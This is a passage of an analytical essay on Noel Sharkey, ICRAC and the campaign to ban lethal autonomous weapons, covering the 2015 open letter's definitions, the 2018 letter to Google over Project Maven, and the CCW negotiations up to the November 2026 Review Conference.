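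In *Piecemeal Arguments Against Banning Killer Robots*, Wendell Wallach replied to a similar case by the writer Jerry Kaplan that examples of machines outperforming soldiers miss the central point. Such examples leave out how often the weapons would be used. If autonomous weapons halve the number of civilians killed in each attack, but leaders order three attacks where they would have ordered one, civilian deaths rise by half. Nobody knows whether the number of attacks would grow that much, so neither Ackerman's argument nor the letter's could show that its policy would save more lives. The comparison with cars also fails, because other road users don't try to deceive a car the way an enemy would try to deceive a weapon.

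Galliott suspected that many signatories were afraid of sentient robots. Walsh denied this, since the letter does not mention sentience and he thought stupid machines would be bad enough. But Dvorsky, who had signed, wrote that he wanted to avoid a contest between AI systems smarter than humans, fighting too fast for people to follow or control. Sharkey's campaign had begun with nearly the opposite worry, that armies would trust machines that were too stupid.

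### What "offensive" means for a ship's gun

None of ICRAC's declarations had limited the ban to *offensive* weapons. The 2015 letter did, but it did not define the word, and "autonomous" was deliberately left loose. Walsh told Communications of the ACM that the vagueness left room for bargaining at the end of negotiations.

Galliott objected that no robot kills without human intervention, because engineers build it and a commander decides to use it. Ganascia and colleagues traced the letter's wording to the Pentagon's 2012 directive, which describes a weapon that, "once activated", can select and engage targets without "further" intervention by an operator. The letter left out both qualifications. The directive's full wording avoids Galliott's objection because it concerns what people do after they switch the weapon on.

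Galliott's better example was the automatic gun that many warships carry against missiles. Once the crew switches it to automatic mode, it detects approaching missiles by radar, classifies them as threats, aims and fires, without a sailor choosing each target. The gun therefore fits the letter's definition, but Galliott observed that nobody objects to it, because it is used far out at sea, where there are hardly any civilians. Walsh replied that he had "nothing against defensive weapons".

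The answer changes with the document, and it changes again if the crew points the same gun at small boats with people aboard.

| Document | What it would ban | Gun firing at a missile | Gun firing at a crewed boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin Statement, 2010 | Autonomous weapons, with possible exceptions for customary automation and for immediate threats to life | Probably allowed | Probably banned if a person has time to decide |
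| Scientists' Call, 2013 | Weapons that decide autonomously to apply violent force | Banned if read literally | Banned |
| ICRAC mission statement, 2014 | Autonomous weapons in all circumstances, without a definition | Depends on the definition | Depends on the definition, but probably banned |
| 2015 letter | Offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control | Allowed | Allowed if protecting the ship counts as defence |

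The ban in the Scientists' Call would cover very little if switching on or launching a weapon counted as making the decision. A supporter could exempt the gun on the grounds that the sailor who switched it on made the decision, but the same reasoning would exempt a Harpy, which a commander launches to look for radars.

The 2015 letter's weakness is that it would permit autonomous weapons that a state could call defensive. Walsh, who co-organised the letter, gave the South Korean SGR-A1 sentry gun as an example of a robot that kills without human intervention, and it is one of the few existing weapons he cited as a danger. According to Walsh, in automatic mode it identifies and kills people up to four kilometres away unless they clearly surrender. Because it guards a border, South Korea could call it defensive, and the letter would then permit it.

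Russell instead justified exempting missile defences on the grounds that they "don't kill anyone". This is a better test because it depends on the target and not on who started the fight. But his claim is not quite true, since Patriot missile defences had killed friendly airmen in the Iraq war. One researcher who refused to sign suggested in The Conversation's *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots* that the exemption was political, because governments had spent billions on such systems and would never support banning them.

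### The 2018 letter to Google

In May 2018 ICRAC addressed a company instead of governments, with an open letter to the leaders of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Lucy Suchman of Lancaster University, Lilly Irani of the University of California, San Diego, and Asaro wrote the letter. Nearly 300 academics had signed it by the day of its release, according to The Register's *Boffins urge Google to drop military contract*. ICRAC's *Researchers in Support of Google Employees* lists 1,179 signatures as of 25 June 2018, with Sharkey's among the first hundred.

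The letter concerned Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to label objects in drone footage for human analysts. Google supplied software and engineers. More than 3,100 of its employees had protested, and the academics wrote in support of them. They asked Google and Alphabet to:

- end the Maven contract;
- commit not to develop military technologies, and not to let armed forces use the personal data the companies had collected;
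- pledge to take no part in developing, making, trading or using autonomous weapons, and to support efforts to ban them.

Google said in its defence that its tools only helped to recognise objects in unclassified footage. The signatories replied that commanders would be tempted to reduce or remove human review as they came to see the software as reliable. The Pentagon already planned to install image analysis on the drones themselves, including armed ones. The signatories thought it was "just a short step" from there to drones that kill without human supervision.

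The first part of this prediction has some support from the experiments on automation bias that Sharkey had cited to the UN a month earlier. The last part is a guess about what commanders and governments will choose. An air force can put recognition software on an armed drone and still require a person to approve each attack. But the software is the hard part to build, and once it is installed, only a policy prevents the drone from attacking without that approval.

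The signatories' second objection, which did not depend on autonomy, was that Maven would involve Google in targeted killing, including strikes on people whose behaviour, seen from the air, merely fit a pattern. Analysts had counted adult males as militants, and the signatories argued that more accurate image recognition could not correct such a rule. Suchman told the Future of Life Institute, in *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google's Involvement With Military* (2018), that she feared more "profiling and guilt by association". With this objection, ICRAC returned to the issue of piloted drones, which it had nearly dropped from its demands in 2014.

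The second demand also went much further than a treaty on autonomous weapons. It would stop Google from writing software for the ship's gun, or for a military system with a person in full control. Sharkey's scale was more permissive than this demand. That April he had called computer-made target lists possibly acceptable, and Maven's labels left more of the work to people than those lists did.

In spring 2018, academics boycotted KAIST, a South Korean university, over its work on autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute called the boycott successful but did not name the signatories, so Sharkey's participation is unconfirmed. In July, researchers and companies made a pledge in Stockholm. The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) commits its signatories to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of such weapons.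 The 2015 letter included no such commitment. Russell had said that a signatory could in theory build AI weapons to defend a country against an unprovoked AI attack while still arguing for a ban. The World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots* (2018) reported that 150 companies and more than 2,400 individuals backed the pledge, but it does not name Sharkey among the signatories, and his signature is unconfirmed.

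## Have governments and companies done what the documents asked?

Governments held the talks that ICRAC asked for in 2009, but by November 2026 they had not agreed on a treaty. Google met some of the demands in the 2018 letter and later withdrew its promise about weapons.

### The demand for talks

Eighty-seven countries took part in the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons, held in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014. Two days later, Sharkey announced in a post for ICRAC that the committee had fulfilled "the first part" of its founding mission. He quoted the 2009 text only as far as the proposed ban on armed autonomous systems. The text's other proposals were outside the meeting's subject.

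Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan called for a ban on autonomous weapons. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom stressed meaningful human control, while the United States spoke of "appropriate" human involvement, which leaves more to each army's judgement. No country argued vigorously for the weapons, though Israel and the Czech Republic spoke of them as desirable. Of the 24 countries that discussed what to do next, none objected to further talks. They risked little by agreeing, since any member state could later block the result.

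### The demand for a treaty

Support for binding rules then spread well beyond those five states, but the published figures measure different things. The highest, 152, is the number of countries that voted for a General Assembly resolution in December 2023, with four against and 11 abstaining. Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that the resolution confirmed that autonomous weapons must respect the laws of war. Opponents of a treaty agree with that, so the vote is poor evidence of support for a treaty.

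Campaigners count 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). Fewer were ready to negotiate one from the text that the CCW's expert group was drafting. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 in August 2026, including 66 CCW members. Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament meetings, reported only 42 in September 2025. A UN working paper (2025) from that November lists 44, among them France, Germany, Italy and Sweden, which all have substantial arms industries.

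They offered to negotiate "an instrument", which can mean a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines. The expert group finished its work on 4 September 2026 without settling which it would be. According to a UN transcript, the group had reached consensus on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature".

The campaigners' proposal had also become more detailed than the total ban ICRAC demanded in 2014. In 2025 Human Rights Watch called for a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control, and would regulate other autonomous systems. The treaty would still prohibit everything that Sharkey's 2017 definition covers. It could allow a ship's gun that fires only at missiles, if the crew had enough control over it.

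### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's members had to decide what to do with the expert group's text at their Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set that year as the deadline for launching negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching them. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots announced its count of supportive states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons at mid-point*.

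According to the campaign, about a dozen states, including the United States, Russia and Israel, opposed binding rules. The American delegation had set out its reasons in a working paper on 4 November, which Edwards summarises. The delegation argued that international humanitarian law already applies to these weapons, that governments can adopt and update voluntary rules faster, and that a treaty would create a separate set of rules for the countries that ratified it. It also said that nobody had shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians. Instead of a treaty, it proposed that the expert group spend five more years on a non-binding instrument.

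The point about speed is somewhat persuasive against a treaty that names particular technologies, but less so against rules for the operator, such as Sharkey's. The complaint about separate rules applies to every treaty that some states refuse to join, including the ban on anti-personnel mines.

The United States makes an argument about civilians that is close to Arkin's, and it reverses the burden of proof in the Scientists' Call by asking for evidence that the weapons cannot be lawful. But "autonomous functions" covers much more than choosing whom to attack. A bomb that steers itself to a building chosen by a pilot has such functions, and its accuracy does not show whether a machine should choose the building.

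Because decisions required consensus, the opponents had far more influence than their numbers would suggest. Russia held up the conference on its first day by objecting to the agenda. Løvold (2026) describes what happened to the proposal after that in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He works for Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty, but his account of the wording agrees with the news agencies' reports where they overlap.

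| Stage | Proposed task for the next two years |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" suggested in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
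| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The majority made most of these concessions to get Russia and the United States to agree. Russia's chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, confirmed to AFP that some countries had objected to the word (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

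Early on 21 November, the 128 member states agreed, in Thöni's words, to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. He expected the work to establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it permits but states can regulate. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), the mandate itself no longer mentions prohibitions, and the resulting rules could be binding or optional.

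Løvold concluded that Russia and the United States had got what they wanted. That is largely true of Russia, but the United States had asked for five years and a result that was non-binding from the start. It accepted two years and left open whether the result would be binding. The members also moved forward a little, since the expert group's task had been only to formulate *elements* of an instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" while allowing that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes a Swiss foreign ministry statement welcoming "a significant step forward". But any member can still block the finished text in 2028.

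States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one outside the CCW, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Opponents could not veto such a treaty, but it would not bind them, so it would have to influence them through stigma, as Walsh described in 2015.

### ICRAC's voice since 2025

The UN General Assembly, which decides by vote, held its own consultations on autonomous weapons in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025. Peter Asaro delivered ICRAC's statements on ethics and technology. He welcomed the session on ethics and said the CCW's expert meetings had not held a substantive discussion focused mainly on the subject for many years. Matthew Breay Bolton, who co-directs a disarmament institute at Pace University, gave the statement on security and asked delegates to consider the safety of people and the natural environment as well as stability between states.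 A month earlier, ICRAC had sent the secretary-general a submission on military uses of AI in general. In August 2026, ICRAC's news page listed no statements after those from May 2025.

Sharkey delivered none of these statements, and he seems to have become less prominent since Asaro took over as chair. AFP, the Associated Press and NPR quoted Max Tegmark and officials of Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross in their reports on the Review Conference, but they did not quote Sharkey.

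The Red Cross's legal adviser, Georgia Hinds, made an argument similar to Sharkey's, telling NPR that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is "not something that you can fix with better technology". Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, argued that a machine must never have the power to decide whether a person lives, much as ICRAC's founders had in 2009. Hinds and Türk may not have taken the idea from ICRAC, because many organisations had adopted it by then.

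### Are autonomous weapons in use?

The campaign wanted autonomous weapons banned before armies had them, but some kinds were already in service when it began. The Harpy, which finds and attacks radars, was in service before the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) was founded.

There is less evidence about weapons that hunt people. ABC News reported in November 2026 that, according to activists, armies have already used drones that can strike independently, in "some select instances" but not on a wide scale. NPR's correspondent wrote the same day that people remain in control of the drones killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, though "very remotely". Both reports can be true if independent strikes are rare.

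Much of what the press calls killer robots is not autonomous in the usual sense. Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with ICRAC co-founder Robert Sparrow, warns in its introduction that armies increasingly use AI to direct weapons "with minimal human oversight". That could describe an officer who approves a computer's suggestion in a few seconds. Sharkey rejected this arrangement in 2018, but it does not make the weapon autonomous, because a person still authorises the attack.

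Outsiders often cannot tell whether a pilot or software chose the target. The wreckage can look the same whether a pilot chose a vehicle and let software finish the approach after jamming cut the radio link, or the software chose the vehicle itself. Sharkey foresaw this problem in 2010, and it makes both the activists' claims and armies' assurances hard to check.

The 2015 open letter predicted that deployment would be feasible "within years, not decades", and the reports of isolated use suggest that this was right. Autonomous weapons, which the letter said would become the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", had not spread widely on the battlefield by late 2026. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that some are already easy to buy or build, even for individuals and criminal groups. If so, widespread use may depend more on whether armies and armed groups choose to use these weapons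 than on whether they can get them.

Drones of all kinds are already killing civilians in large numbers. NPR reports that the UN attributed 80 per cent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026 to drones. The new CCW mandate covers only lethal autonomous weapons, so it will not bring the limits on piloted drones that the Berlin signatories wanted in 2010. Their other demands have not been met either. States have adopted no ban on robotic space weapons, and Russia has developed Poseidon, an uncrewed torpedo designed to carry a nuclear warhead.

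### Google's promise and its withdrawal

Google responded to its critics within weeks of ICRAC's May 2018 letter. Diane Greene, the head of its cloud business, told employees on 1 June that the company would not renew the Project Maven contract when it expired in 2019. Six days later Google published its AI principles and promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, one of the first signatories, noted in *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology* (2018) that Google would still work with the military.

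Google did less than the academics had asked on every point. It let the contract run out instead of terminating it, and ruled out weapons but not other military work. On personal data, it promised only not to build surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". Its principles did not include support for a treaty against autonomous weapons.

In February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons from its principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should cooperate to support national security. Google kept a general commitment to international law and human rights, which does not forbid a company to make weapons. A company can revise its principles whenever its interests change, and the academics could not hold Google to them. The Pentagon continued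 Project Maven with other contractors, including Palantir, after Google left.

Google's employees probably deserve most of the credit for the company's 2018 concessions. They had protested before the academics wrote their letter, and some resigned. Google needed their skills and feared losing them. The letter gave the protest outside support and a fuller argument.

### How much did Sharkey and the documents cause?

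The most detailed case for Sharkey's influence comes from his employer, the University of Sheffield. *Shaping international policy and stimulating international public debate on Autonomous Weapons Systems* is a case study the university prepared for the Research Excellence Framework, which helps decide how much public research money British universities receive. Sheffield therefore had a financial incentive to make his influence look large, and it chose which testimonials to quote.

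Some of the evidence for Sharkey's influence is strong. The director of Human Rights Watch's arms division said his work was "hugely influential" in the organisation's 2012 report, *Losing Humanity*, and the university lists 17 pages of the report that cite him. Philip Alston, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, said Sharkey had influenced his own 2010 report and his successor's 2013 report. The 2013 report cites Sharkey on two pages, so his influence on it is harder to judge.

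An adviser at the French defence ministry praised Sharkey's "crucial contribution" to putting the ethics of robotic weapons on the French and European defence agenda. France proposed the 2014 CCW meeting, and although the adviser does not claim that Sharkey inspired the proposal, the praise is the closest the evidence comes to linking him with a government's decision.

The University of Sheffield attributes these effects to his research articles, briefings and more than 340 media appearances, and does not mention the Berlin Statement or the Scientists' Call. The Call may have helped, but the only evidence is that ICRAC released it about a month before the CCW's members agreed to hold their first meeting. ICRAC's founders dated serious discussion among governments to November 2012, three years after the group's first appeal.

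Sharkey probably did more to start the talks through people who used his arguments than through any declaration he signed. Human Rights Watch had the staff and contacts to build a coalition, and the rapporteurs could put the issue into official UN reports. Without Sharkey, they would have lacked an expert who spoke out early and persistently, though they might have found another, particularly once the Pentagon issued a policy on autonomous weapons for them to criticise.

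Sharkey's influence on the states that could block a treaty was much weaker. According to the University of Sheffield, American officer training and an academy for officers from former Soviet states had both incorporated elements of his research by 2013. But the United States and Russia still opposed binding rules in 2026.
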